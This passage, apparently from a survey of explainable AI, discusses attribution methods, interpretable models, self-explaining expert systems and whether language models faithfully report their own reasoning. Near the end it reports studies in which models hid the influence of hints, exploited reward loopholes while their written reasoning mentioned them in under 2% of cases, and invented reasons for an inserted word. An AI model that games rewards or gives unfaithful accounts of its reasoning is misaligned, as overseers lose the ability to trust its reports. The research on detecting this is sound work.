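The software could tell the formulas apart by varying the two inputs independently. But that would mean running the models on people unlike anyone in the training data, for whom a neural network's output may be close to arbitrary. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this problem in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that an attribution predict the effects of specified changes to the input and that the model's training have covered inputs changed in that way. The paper argues that the usual methods fail one condition or the other. Gradient methods measure the response to tiny changes, which is a bad guide to the response to larger ones. Perturbation methods remove or replace inputs, which gives the model inputs outside its training distribution.

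*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The two lenders' formulas are equally accurate, but a faithful ranking puts years in the job above years at the address for one lender and below it for the other. A ranking that is complete enough to compare the two inputs, and stable enough to stay the same for both formulas, must be wrong about one of them. This should concern anyone who hopes to learn from such a ranking what really predicts repayment, though it needn't concern the applicant, who only wants a faithful account of the model that refused her.

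Even an exact attribution can mislead someone who wants to know what to do. Suppose the lender replaces "2 × income" with a curve that gives 8 points for an income of 4, 7 points for an income of 5 and 10 points on average. The applicant's income still contributes 8 − 10 = −2. She might conclude that she should earn more, but raising her income to 5 would lower her score from 3 to 2.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, a user of SHAP or a similar method cannot in general do better than random guessing at whether raising an input will raise the output. Linear models such as the lending formula are an exception. The paper recommends first deciding which question to answer and then running the model many times to answer it. For the applicant, that means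 running the model with higher incomes, which is how one finds a counterfactual.

These methods were also designed for models that turn one input into one output. Zhu and colleagues doubt that they suit systems of AI agents, which plan and act over many steps. An early mistake can affect every later step, and an attribution for the last step may not show where the mistake began.

### Recent tests of faithfulness

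Testing an attribution method is hard because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, there is no true attribution to compare it with. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that most metrics therefore show only how a method performs relative to other methods. One can still check whether the attributions fit the model's behaviour.

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, did this with SHAP and LIME. They trained 85 models to predict Californian house prices and 85 to predict wine quality, then kept those whose error was within 15% of the best model's, which left 16 house-price models and 27 wine models. They then shifted individual inputs by a fixed amount and compared the effects with the attributions. The table shows how often the two did not match.

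| Mismatch | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top-ranked input did not move the prediction more than the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| A supposedly irrelevant input changed the prediction or the explanation | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two inputs were out of proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

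The attributions were much better than chance. The correlation between an input's rank and its actual effect was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on the housing data, and about 0.3 for both on the wine data, compared with roughly zero for random attributions. But LIME ranked the same input first for nearly all 27 wine models. SHAP ranked different inputs first for 10 to 12% of the pairs of models, and in most of those cases the models' actual sensitivities didn't support the difference.

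Spieker and colleagues warn that a mismatch does not always mean the explanation is faulty, and the lending formula shows why. Income and years in the job each contribute −2 to the applicant's score, but one more unit of income adds two points and one more year adds one. An exact Shapley account can therefore fail the proportionality test, because it compares the applicant with the average, while the test measures the effect of changing her figures. The 6% and 26% in the top row are harder to justify, since most people would expect the "most important" input to matter more than the least important one, whatever the comparison.

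The tests can also be unfair to some methods. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that common metrics for language models may penalise some methods merely because using their scores to decide what to delete removes more information. The paper corrects for the expected loss of information before comparing the methods.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

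Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should not use black boxes with added explanations for high-stakes decisions when they could use interpretable models. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes. If an explanation matched the original model completely, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has no reason to trust the explanation or the model.

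An explanation must also do more than match a system's outputs. COMPAS is a proprietary program used in the US justice system to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks it quite possible that COMPAS does not use race beyond its correlation with inputs such as age and criminal history. Two models can produce closely matching outputs while using different inputs, as the two lenders' formulas do. She would call such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

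Rudin also denies that interpretability usually requires giving up accuracy, at least with structured data such as loan applications. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped much more, because it let the team find and correct problems in the data. A model with three rules about age and past crimes is as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. With that many entries, a 1% rate of typing errors would leave at least one mistake in more than half of the questionnaires.

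An explanation can leave things out without being false. It is exactly true that the applicant would have passed with an income of 5, though this statement describes only a small part of the model's behavior. The claim that "explanations must be wrong" is therefore too strong, although it is a good objection to a surrogate offered as a replica of the model. The practical argument for using readable models still holds. If a readable formula predicts repayment as well as a neural network, it is hard to see why a lender should use the network and then try to explain it.

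Sokol and Flach accept this for tables of data but doubt that it holds for images and sound, where neural networks do better. They add that some organisations have to explain systems they already own. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* tries to extend interpretability by design to language models. For instance, if the explanation method masks parts of a text, the model should be trained on masked text.

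### Approximation and purpose

Lundberg and Lee agree with Rudin that a simple model is its own best explanation but, unlike her, think a complex model can be explained only through a simpler approximation. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring defend such approximations (*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, 2025). They cite the philosopher Andrés Páez, who observes that idealisations are important to scientific understanding although they are literally false. They also point out that doctors' explanations often do not match how they reached a judgment, and people rely on them anyway. Sokol and Flach give the example of an underground railway map, which misrepresents distances but still helps passengers reach the right station.

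The map also shows the limits of this defence. A passenger who uses it to decide whether to walk between two stations may underestimate the distance. Most passengers know that the map is not to scale, just as physicists know when they can ignore friction, but an applicant who receives the weights of a surrogate generally does not know where they stop being accurate. So the fact that scientists approximate justifies an explanation only for purposes that somebody has stated and tested.

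Hatherley and colleagues report tests of whether explanations serve some purposes. In one study, radiologists working with AI detected lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the system highlighted the relevant parts of the X-ray than with the black box alone. In another, explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would respond to changed inputs, an ability Hatherley and colleagues call functional understanding. They also report contrary results, including post hoc methods that produced reassuring explanations for completely untrained models, and teams that performed worse with explanations than without. The successes show that some of these explanations are useful for particular tasks. Hatherley and colleagues claim no more than that, since they reject the idea of a single solution to the black-box problem.

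Scientists often have the more ambitious aim of learning about the world from a model that predicts it well. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model could not achieve this alone, because a model can predict outcomes without working the way the world does. The lender can learn from a faithful explanation that its network marks people down for debt, but not that debt causes them to default. The explanation can suggest this causal link as a hypothesis, which the lender would have to check with other evidence.

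Under Köhl and colleagues' definition, a system that people can explain only from outside can still be explainable in a given respect. The lender's neural network may be explainable to the applicant with respect to what would have got her the loan, even though nobody can yet explain why it treats debt as it does. Specifying the respect seems better than simply calling the system explainable or unexplainable. A vendor who sells the network as "explainable" without saying in what respect invites the misunderstanding that worries Rudin.

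### Looking inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a trained network compute. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, contrasts this with LIME and SHAP, which show how a model's output depends on its inputs but not how the model computes that output.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four conditions for explanations in that field. An explanation must be about the network itself rather than the larger system around it, refer to things that exist inside the network, trace a continuous chain of causes, and make testable predictions. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), spells out the conditions.

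Suppose both lenders in the town used neural networks. A researcher might find a group of units in one network that responds to years at the current address, and trace its effect on the score. She could then predict that suppressing those units would remove the advantage given to long-settled applicants, and abandon her explanation if it did not. By examining both networks this way, she could tell them apart even if their scores agreed on every available case. A surrogate also makes testable predictions, but its weights need not correspond to anything inside the network. Mechanistic accounts, when they succeed, are therefore explanations in a stronger sense.

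It is less clear whether they will succeed widely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract, but they say the field's success depends on a conjecture, the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think the field still has to clarify its concepts and examine its assumptions about explanation.

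Applying attribution to a model's internal parts does not make it reliable either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 features inside a language model and compared each feature's attributed importance with the actual effect of adjusting that feature. The correlation was only 0.26 in one set-up and 0.28 in another, and SHAP did no better than chance at predicting the direction of the effect. In the set-up with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the features, the probe's weights predicted direction considerably better, with a correlation of 0.41.

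Mechanistic explanations also come from outside the system, because researchers produce them post hoc, by studying a finished network. Oh and Jin add that a detailed account of a network's circuits reveals more about the network than an attribution does, but still cannot establish how the world works. None of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four conditions refers to an explainee, so a correct account of the lender's network could meet all of them even if only the researcher who discovered it could follow it. Somebody would still have to explain the refusal to the applicant.

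## Systems that explain themselves

Some systems explain their own behaviour, whereas surrogates, attributions and mechanistic accounts come from someone or something else. One of the earliest such systems, the medical program MYCIN, could explain itself simply by printing the rules it had used.

### MYCIN's "why" and "how"

Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections. Most of its medical knowledge consisted of rules supplied by experts. Under Rule 9, for example, an organism with a negative Gram stain and a round shape is probably *Neisseria*, with a certainty of 0.8. The program worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism. It looked for rules that could achieve the goal, then for the facts those rules required. If no rule could supply a fact, it asked the doctor.

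*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, shows how a doctor could respond to such a question. In a sample consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists three facts it has already established and adds that if the infection did not start in hospital, Rule 37 points to a particular family of bacteria. When the doctor types WHY again, the program replies that it needs the category to identify the organism. The doctor can also type HOW to ask where a fact came from. The program cites Rule 27 for one fact and replies "You said so" for the Gram stain.

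MYCIN could answer questions because it kept a record of the consultation, called the history tree. Each point in the tree was a goal, stored with the rules the program had tried, whether each had succeeded, and what had made any of them fail. The program answered WHY by going up the tree from the current question to the goal it served, and HOW by going down to the rules and replies underneath. The developers had built all the rules from a library of 60 basic expressions, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into a sentence.

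The program could also explain why it had not reached a particular conclusion. If a doctor asked why it had not identified the organism as *Neisseria*, it would find the rules that could have led to that conclusion and report why they had not applied. In the sample consultation, Rule 9 did not apply because it requires a round organism and this one was rod-shaped.

MYCIN's design almost guaranteed faithful explanations, because the system printed the same rules it ran. But its behaviour also depended on the code that selected and applied the rules, which the explanation software did not read. Instead, the programmers used their own knowledge of that code to write a separate routine for each type of question. If someone had changed how MYCIN selected rules without updating these routines, some of its explanations would have been wrong.

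### What a faithful trace leaves out

Wallis and Shortliffe's *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* describes two weaknesses in MYCIN's explanations. MYCIN usually cited one rule at a time, so a doctor who wanted to understand the overall reasoning had to ask for all the rules involved. The rules also left out many of the medical reasons behind them. For example, MYCIN recommended two drugs together for one dangerous infection. The drugs reinforce each other, but the rule did not mention this because MYCIN could reach the right answer without it. A faithful trace of MYCIN's reasoning therefore could not include it.

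Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype that stored chains of causes, with a complexity rating for each concept. The user states her expertise on a scale from 1 to 10. The program's explanation includes the concepts rated between that number and a slightly higher limit, along with the end of the chain. In their example, a user with an expertise of 3 asks how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones, and the limit is 5. She learns that the gland raises the calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. If she asks for more detail, the limit rises to 7, and the program adds the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine. It still leaves out cyclic AMP, a signalling molecule rated 9.

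This kind of explanation omits some steps in the stored chain but adds none, so it is shorter than a full trace and no less accurate, provided the program reasons with that same chain.

### Reconstructive explanation

Wick and Thompson (1992) departed further from the trace in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*. They thought that existing explanations suited the engineers who maintained a system much better than the people who used it. They argued that a good explanation often has to reorganise the actual reasoning substantially and add information to support the result. They treated explaining as a separate problem that needs its own knowledge of the subject.

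Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguishes the line of reasoning, which the system followed to reach its answer, from the line of explanation, which a separate process builds afterwards. This process takes some elements of the reasoning and looks for "plausible connections" between them. Wick thinks human experts explain themselves in much the same way. They remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill the gaps from other sources, such as textbooks, which may be one reason their explanations are so good.

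Wick also mentions that this freedom allows an explanation to substitute an easier strategy when the system's own is too complicated for the user. Suppose the lender's neural network refuses the applicant, and a reconstructive program writes that people with large debts and little time in their jobs often struggle to repay. The letter is clear and may be true of borrowers in general, but it doesn't give the real reason if the network refused her because of her postcode.

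Wick's article distinguishes explanations of decisions from explanations of the world. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe MYCIN's two drugs wants to know why the combination works, and she can learn this from a pharmacology textbook even if MYCIN never used that fact. An engineer looking for a bug needs to know which rule the program applied. A reconstruction can be an excellent explanation of the world, but it misleads when someone presents it as an explanation of the decision, which is how the applicant would naturally read the lender's letter.

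A reconstruction can also check the system. Wick suggests that trying to justify a rule the system has learned from experience might reveal exceptions that the learning process missed. This works only because the line of explanation is independent of the line of reasoning. If the reconstructive program could find no good reason to refuse an applicant, the lender should look at her case again.

Builders of expert systems were therefore already familiar with the choice between a faithful trace and a more readable account. William Swartout's work in the early 1980s partly removed the need to choose. His software wrote a program for advising on doses of the heart drug digitalis and recorded the medical principles behind each piece of code. The explanations could then include reasons that the finished program did not need in order to run. Wick calls the explanations excellent, but reports that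 the information seemed best suited to engineers.

### The MAB-EX loop

Expert systems mostly advised people at a terminal who could ask why. A car that brakes for no visible reason has to explain itself to someone who may not know an explanation is available. In *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues proposed a general design for such machines, called MAB-EX after its four phases: monitor, analyse, build and explain. They adapted it from a loop IBM had proposed for systems that adjust their own behaviour.

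Their main example is a road narrowed by roadworks. Approaching cars register with a controller, which tells each driver to pass or stop. One driver has to stop although the roadworks are on the other side and her lane looks clear. The loop would handle her case as follows:

1. Monitor: the software records the car's position and the controller's response.
2. Analyse: it checks whether anyone needs an explanation. The driver may have asked for one, or the system may have behaved in a way that calls for one. Here the designers have specified that a car stopped in this lane always does.
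3. Build: it consults an explanation model, which links events to the system's reactions, and finds the cause. A car that the driver may not see yet is coming through from the other side, and an emergency vehicle has registered to follow it.
4. Explain: it turns this result into a message that suits the recipient, using a model of what she prefers and can understand. An engineer might get more detail, and another machine would get data instead of sentences.

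A learning component updates both models. If a car makes an emergency manoeuvre in extreme weather that its explanation model does not cover, the system cannot explain the manoeuvre immediately, but it may be able to later, once an algorithm or a human expert has added the case. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022) notes that building explanations dynamically makes most sense for systems too complex for designers to foresee every situation that will need explaining.

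Blumreiter and colleagues sketch two ways to build the explanation, which differ much as a reconstruction differs from a trace. One uses a tree of causes, with "vehicle stops" at the root and possible reasons on the branches. Each reason has a condition, such as the presence of an emergency vehicle. The software checks which conditions hold and reports the matching reasons. Engineers can write the tree at any time and attach it to an existing system with little or no change to that system.

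However, the tree is not guaranteed to match the controller. Suppose a faulty sensor makes the controller stop the car just as an emergency vehicle approaches. The condition for "emergency vehicle" holds, so the driver receives a plausible but false explanation. Blumreiter and colleagues write only that a condition shows whether something "could be a plausible reason" for the event.

The alternative is to write the system's required behaviour as short scenarios that a computer can run. In one scenario, a car may not enter while others are coming through from the opposite direction, and an attached note gives the oncoming cars as the reason. Blumreiter and colleagues point out that the same scenarios can also serve as the controller's final code. Then the rule that stopped the car also supplies the explanation, as in MYCIN. Someone still has to write the notes correctly, but the explanation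 can no longer cite a rule that played no part in the decision.

### Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde's review

In *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) reviewed the research on systems that explain themselves. They searched four databases in April 2025, found 507 papers, and kept 105 after reading. Only 56 of the 105 defined explainability, even implicitly. They define self-explainability as the ability "to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime", and 24 papers met this definition.

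As the review defines it, an explanation of behaviour must mention the behaviour itself, the important features of the situation, at least one reason, and the steps that shaped the behaviour. "Because of your debt" is not enough, but "we refused you because your debt brought your score below the cut-off" might qualify.

Beyer and colleagues excluded every method based on LIME or SHAP because these methods only rank inputs by importance. They similarly rejected most heatmaps of medical images, because a heatmap shows which pixels mattered, but the doctor must still work out how those pixels relate to the diagnosis. By the same reasoning, the list "debt −3, income −2, years in job −2" would not explain the refusal to the applicant.

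The exclusion is harder to defend once a lender turns the list into prose. A simple template could produce "You scored seven points less than our average applicant, mainly because of your debt." Something close to this seems to meet the review's definition, since one of its 24 papers describes a system for an aircraft assembly line that identifies the most important inputs to a neural network, then presents them with an analysis of bottlenecks and a written report. The definition therefore mostly adds requirements about how an attribution is presented, and doesn't require the stated reason to be the real one.

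"At runtime" is not very restrictive either. Beyer and colleagues allow explanations during an event, shortly after it, or much later as part of an investigation.

The review also proposes six levels of self-explainability, modelled on the levels of vehicle autonomy. Each level includes the abilities of those below it.

| Level | What the system can do | What a lending program might do |
|---|---|---|
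| 0 | Gives no explanation | Prints "refused" |
| 1 | Has an explanation that someone can call up | Shows the reason if the applicant clicks a button |
| 2 | Recognises when its behaviour needs explaining, and explains it unprompted | Sends the reason with every refusal |
| 3 | Adapts explanations to different groups | Writes a letter for the applicant and a report for the auditor |
| 4 | Improves its explanations or elaborates on request | Answers the applicant's follow-up questions |
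| 5 | Explains all past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to every relevant group | Also tells her how next year's application would turn out |

The review's list of ratings puts five working systems at Level 2, eight at Level 1, and none higher. The other eleven papers only describe concepts. The review uses the term "self-explainability" only for Level 2 and above and calls Level 1 "ready" for it, so by its scale only five of the 24 papers describe a working self-explaining system. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge some flexibility in their selection. They single out MAB-EX as the most promising idea. Their text places it at Level 4 as a concept, but the list of ratings gives it a 3.

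The levels measure how much initiative a system takes and how well it adapts to its audience, not how accurate its explanations are. MYCIN answered questions at length and almost always faithfully, but only when a doctor asked. Beyer and colleagues say that such systems are at best "ready", so MYCIN would be at Level 1. A car that detected something unusual and volunteered a reason from a fixed list would be at Level 2, even if it often picked the wrong reason. Buyers should therefore ask for evidence of faithfulness as well as a level. This evidence may be hard to get, since the review found no accepted standard for evaluating self-explanations and no tests of their robustness.

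### Where the system ends

The word "self" suggests that the explanation comes from inside the system. Beyer and colleagues say it does, but they also allow a higher-level external component to explain the system, because they then count that component as part of an extended system. MAB-EX needs this allowance because its designers say that engineers can add the loop to any kind of computing system.

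This allowance removes much of the difference between self-explanation and explanation from outside. As with the outside company's letter-writing program, a lender could install software that writes letters based on SHAP and call the enlarged system self-explaining, although the software would have no more information about the network than before. Leue and colleagues allow the same result when they write that implementing explainability in a system makes it self-explainable.

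Beyer and colleagues also classified the papers in their review by whether the explaining part looks inside the system. It does so more often in self-explainable approaches than in the rest, but not in all of them.

The source of an explanation is a better guide to its faithfulness than whether the explainer counts as part of the system. MYCIN's answers came from the rules it ran. A tree of causes comes from an engineer's beliefs about the controller, and a SHAP letter comes from the network's inputs and outputs. Redrawing the system's boundary to include or exclude any of these explainers changes neither the information the explainer has access to nor its accuracy.

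Whether the explainer is part of the system still matters in other ways. A built-in explainer can detect that an applicant needs an explanation and provide it immediately, while an outside consultant has to wait to be asked. Building the explainer in also makes clear who is to blame for a false letter, because a lender that sells or operates the whole system can hardly claim that the explanation was someone else's.

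### Whether language models explain themselves

A language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. A lender that used one to assess loan applications could ask the same model for its reasons and get a fluent reply. This makes language models seem to explain themselves more obviously than any other kind of system does.

In one of the papers Beyer and colleagues reviewed, researchers gave a language model web addresses and asked whether each was harmless or a phishing attempt. The model had to justify its answer in no more than forty words and end with a verdict. Beyer and colleagues cite the result as an example of how language models can clarify the reasoning behind their outputs. But a convincing justification is not evidence that the model reached its verdict by that reasoning.

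An explanation is plausible if a reader would find it reasonable, whether or not it is faithful. Language models learn from text in which people often give reasons, so they can write "the applicant's debt is high relative to her income" even if debt didn't affect the result. Such a reply resembles one of Wick's reconstructions, but nobody designed it as one, and readers can't tell from the wording that it might be one.

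A language model's stated reasons can influence its verdict only if it writes them first. The model produces its output one piece at a time, and everything it has already written becomes part of its input. But even when the reasons come first, the verdict may not depend on them, or the model may already have been likely to reach it before writing them.

### Testing stated reasons

Researchers can test faithfulness by adding something to the input that sways the answer, then checking whether it appears in the stated reasons. Suppose the lender copies 200 applications and adds the line "the branch manager dislikes this applicant" to each copy. The model's decision changes in 50 cases, and the manager appears in its stated reasons in 20 of those. The simplest estimate is that its stated reasons include this influence 40% of the time.

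The lender has to allow for chance, because language models can give different answers to the same question. Suppose rerunning the original applications changes 10 of the 200 verdicts. Then about 10 of the 50 changes probably had nothing to do with the manager, and it was correct to leave him out of those explanations. If all 20 mentions came from the other 40 cases, the rate would be 20 out of 40, or 50%.

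A model that mentioned everything in the file would get a perfect score on this test, so the lender should also add lines that have no effect and check that they don't appear in the stated reasons. If the model doesn't mention the manager, its stated reasons may still be true, because debt may have mattered too. The test can also detect only influences that somebody thought to add.

In 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues used this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they arranged the sample questions in the prompt so that the correct answer was always "A". The models then tended to choose "A" on new questions, but their justifications did not mention the pattern.

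Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested newer models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The rates were lower on harder questions, which weakens the hope that hard problems would force a model to write down all the reasoning it relies on.

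The same paper also found that rewarding a model for correct answers at first made its reasoning more faithful, but the improvement levelled off well short of full disclosure. In another experiment, the researchers trained models in six settings where a loophole earned the reward for wrong answers. The models learned to use it almost every time. In five of the settings, their written reasoning mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases, so a supervisor who relied on that reasoning would have missed nearly every use of the loophole.

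Developers have since replaced both models several times, so these percentages may not hold for current systems. They do show that a long, detailed chain of reasoning can omit a factor that decided the answer. Anyone who wants to rely on a newer model's reasoning would have to run the test on that model.

Researchers can also compare a system's explanation with the computation that produced its answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one. This is a correct way to add, but it does not describe what the network had done.

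### Training models to describe themselves

Training only on human text is unlikely to teach a language model to describe its own computations, so some researchers have trained models specifically to do this.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options such as homes or loans by weighing their features. They picked the weights at random, then asked the models how much each feature counted. Because the weights were random, the models could not work them out from common sense. Otherwise, a model that claimed to care about debt might only be repeating what lenders usually say. The models' reports were fairly accurate, and training on examples of correct reports made them more accurate, even for choices the training had not covered.

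If these results carry over, a lender could train its neural network to report the weights 2, −3 and 1 when asked, though the printed formula would still be easier to trust.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what internal features represent, how changes to internal activity affect the output, and which parts of the input matter. A model generally learned to explain itself better than another model learned to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. This suggests that models have some useful access to their own workings. But the correct answers used in training came from external interpretability methods, so any errors in those methods could carry over into the self-descriptions.

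### Experiments on introspection

A model can describe itself accurately without observing anything about itself. It might have learned facts about similar models, or inferred its reasons by rereading its own text, as an outsider could. Researchers who study introspection try to rule out these alternatives.

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this by changing the network's internal activity directly. He recorded the pattern of activity for a concept, added it while the model was working on something unrelated, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. In successful trials, the model reported one and named the concept. It often did so before the concept had influenced its output, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own text.

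The best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.1, detected injected thoughts in only about 20% of trials, even with the most favourable settings. It very rarely reported an injected thought when there was none. Such a report is therefore worth taking seriously, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that no thought was injected.

Another experiment in the same paper raises a more worrying problem for using self-reports as explanations. Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply, as if the model had written it, and asked whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also inserted the matching concept into the model's earlier internal activity, it was more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. The model's claim that it had intended the word was false, even though it depended on the model's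 internal activity and not just on the text.

Other researchers have found no sign of introspection. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 openly available models on grammar and word prediction. They compared each model's statements about a sentence with the probabilities the model assigned to it. A model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model, so the statements showed no sign of knowledge that only the model itself could have.

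These findings are compatible because the experiments used different models and asked about different things. Models may be able to introspect on a concept that an experimenter has just inserted, but not on their judgements about grammar. None of the experiments tested whether a model can report why it refused a loan, a decision that depends on many small influences at once.

### Self-report and outside checks

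Doran, Schulz and Besold reserve the term "truly explainable" for systems that construct their own explanations, and Beyer and colleagues describe systems that explain themselves as the ideal. The applicant would benefit if the lender's system sent her a finished explanation without her having to ask.

But a convenient explanation can still be false, and an outside explainer, such as a clerk with the lending formula, can also deliver a finished explanation. If the lender replaced the clerk with a language model that gave fluent but wrong reasons, the lender's system would meet the demand for self-explanation, but the applicant would understand her refusal less well than before.

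A better argument for self-explanation is that only the system has access to what happened inside it. This was largely true of MYCIN, which kept a record of every rule it tried. It is much less true of language models, because they don't automatically keep a readable record of their reasons and researchers can inspect and alter their internal activity. In experiments by Lindsey and by Li and colleagues, models do seem to have some access to their internal activity, but it is partial, and confirming it required an outside method.

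It seems more reasonable to treat a model's account of itself as one source of evidence, like a witness's testimony. Such an account is useful because it can point to something nobody thought of checking. If the lender's model writes that it refused the applicant because of a gap in her employment history, the lender can remove the gap from a copy of her file and run the model on it several times. If the model still refuses her in nearly every run, the gap was probably not decisive. Attribution and mechanistic methods can provide further checks, though they also have weaknesses.

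Outside checks also depend on the model's stated reasons. A test with added hints covers only the influences that the tester suspects, and a file may contain hundreds of details. The lender can use the stated reasons to choose what to test first, but not to decide when testing is complete, because the model may never mention the decisive detail.

If the lender tries to improve the explanations by rewarding the model for reasons that staff find convincing, the model may learn to write more convincing reasons without relying on them any more than before. It would be safer to reward reasons that pass the test of changing the file, and to keep some tests out of the training so that the lender can still use them to check whether the reasons are faithful.

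## Whether explainability depends on the user

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it. Some philosophers and explainable AI researchers therefore conclude that a system is explainable only to somebody, for some purpose. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) contrasts non-pragmatic theories, which define an explanation as the correct answer to a question, with pragmatic theories, which define it as a good answer for an explainer to give to a particular audience. A correct answer may not be a good one for that audience. The paper argues that pragmatic theories suit AI better, because there is little point in explaining a system to users who don't understand the explanation. It adds that such a theory must not become merely subjective, which is hard to avoid.

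### Explanations as answers to questions

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen set out the best-known pragmatic theory in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and a why-question as having three parts, ⟨P, X, R⟩:

- P, the topic, is the fact that the questioner wants explained.
- X, the contrast class, is P together with the alternatives she has in mind.
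- R, the relevance relation, determines what sort of thing counts as a reason.

An answer has the form "P, rather than the other members of X, because A", where A is true and relevant under R.

In the lending example, the explanation depends on which case the applicant compares her refusal with. When she compares herself with her colleague, the answer is her debt. But suppose she had also applied a year earlier, just before changing jobs, with the same income and debt and three years in her old job. She would have scored 8 − 6 + 3 = 5 and got the loan. If she asks why the lender refused her this time and not last time, the answer is that she changed jobs. Her debt doesn't explain the difference because it was the same both times.

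The kind of reason the user wants (R) matters too. An auditor who asks why the lender refused the applicant may want to know what justifies taking off three points for every 10,000 of debt. Listing the applicant's points doesn't answer that, but repayment records might.

Rosenfeld and Richardson find van Fraassen's theory limited because it gives an explanation no use beyond showing why one possibility won out over others. They contrast it with Peter Achinstein's theory, in which explaining means giving a recipient the knowledge she requests, whatever kind of question she asks. In their example, a neural network scores the similarity of two pictures in a way nobody can follow. Showing the user both pictures can be a sufficient explanation, because she can check the similarity for herself. This standard is very permissive, since the user learns whether to accept the score but nothing about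 how the network produced it.

Van Fraassen's theory has a similar problem, because it hardly restricts the relevance relation R. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that almost any truth could then explain almost anything. If the applicant believes that the planets govern lending, and R is "astrological influence", the position of Mars at her birth could explain why the lender refused her.

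### What people look for in an explanation

Miller's 2019 review of the social sciences, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, supports part of van Fraassen's account with evidence about how people explain things. Besides wanting contrasts, people rarely expect the full set of causes. They pick one or two, favouring causes that are unusual, recent or under somebody's control. They also find causes more satisfying than statistics. "Your debt is too high" will probably satisfy an applicant more than "30% of people like you fail to repay", unless the lender also says why those people fail.

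Selecting which causes to mention can leave out the one the applicant could act on. If most applicants have been in their jobs for only a year but few owe 20,000, a clerk would naturally mention her debt because it is unusual. But if she cannot pay it off, it would be more useful to tell her that two more years in the job would be enough. Much of Miller's evidence also comes from people explaining everyday events and one another's behaviour, so designers should test whether it applies to scoring models before relying on it.

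*Explainable AI in healthcare* observes that many people involved in medical AI want causal explanations, which the available methods often cannot provide. Sokol and Flach would reserve the word "cause" for the output of a causal model.

Contrastive explanations are easy to confuse with counterfactuals. Páez (2020) points out in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that answering "why this rather than that?" requires facts, whereas answering "what would have led to that instead?" requires a hypothetical. If a lender rejects an applicant but approves her colleague, it could give her a contrastive explanation by saying "You owe 20,000 and he owes 10,000." The counterfactual "You would have passed with 6,700 less debt" doesn't by itself tell her why the lender treated them differently.

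### Pragmatic accounts of explainable AI

Páez proposes that XAI should aim at understanding, and that understanding depends on the audience in some ways but not in others. Despite his title, he does not apply van Fraassen's theory to AI. He thinks both that theory and Achinstein's lack any objectivity.

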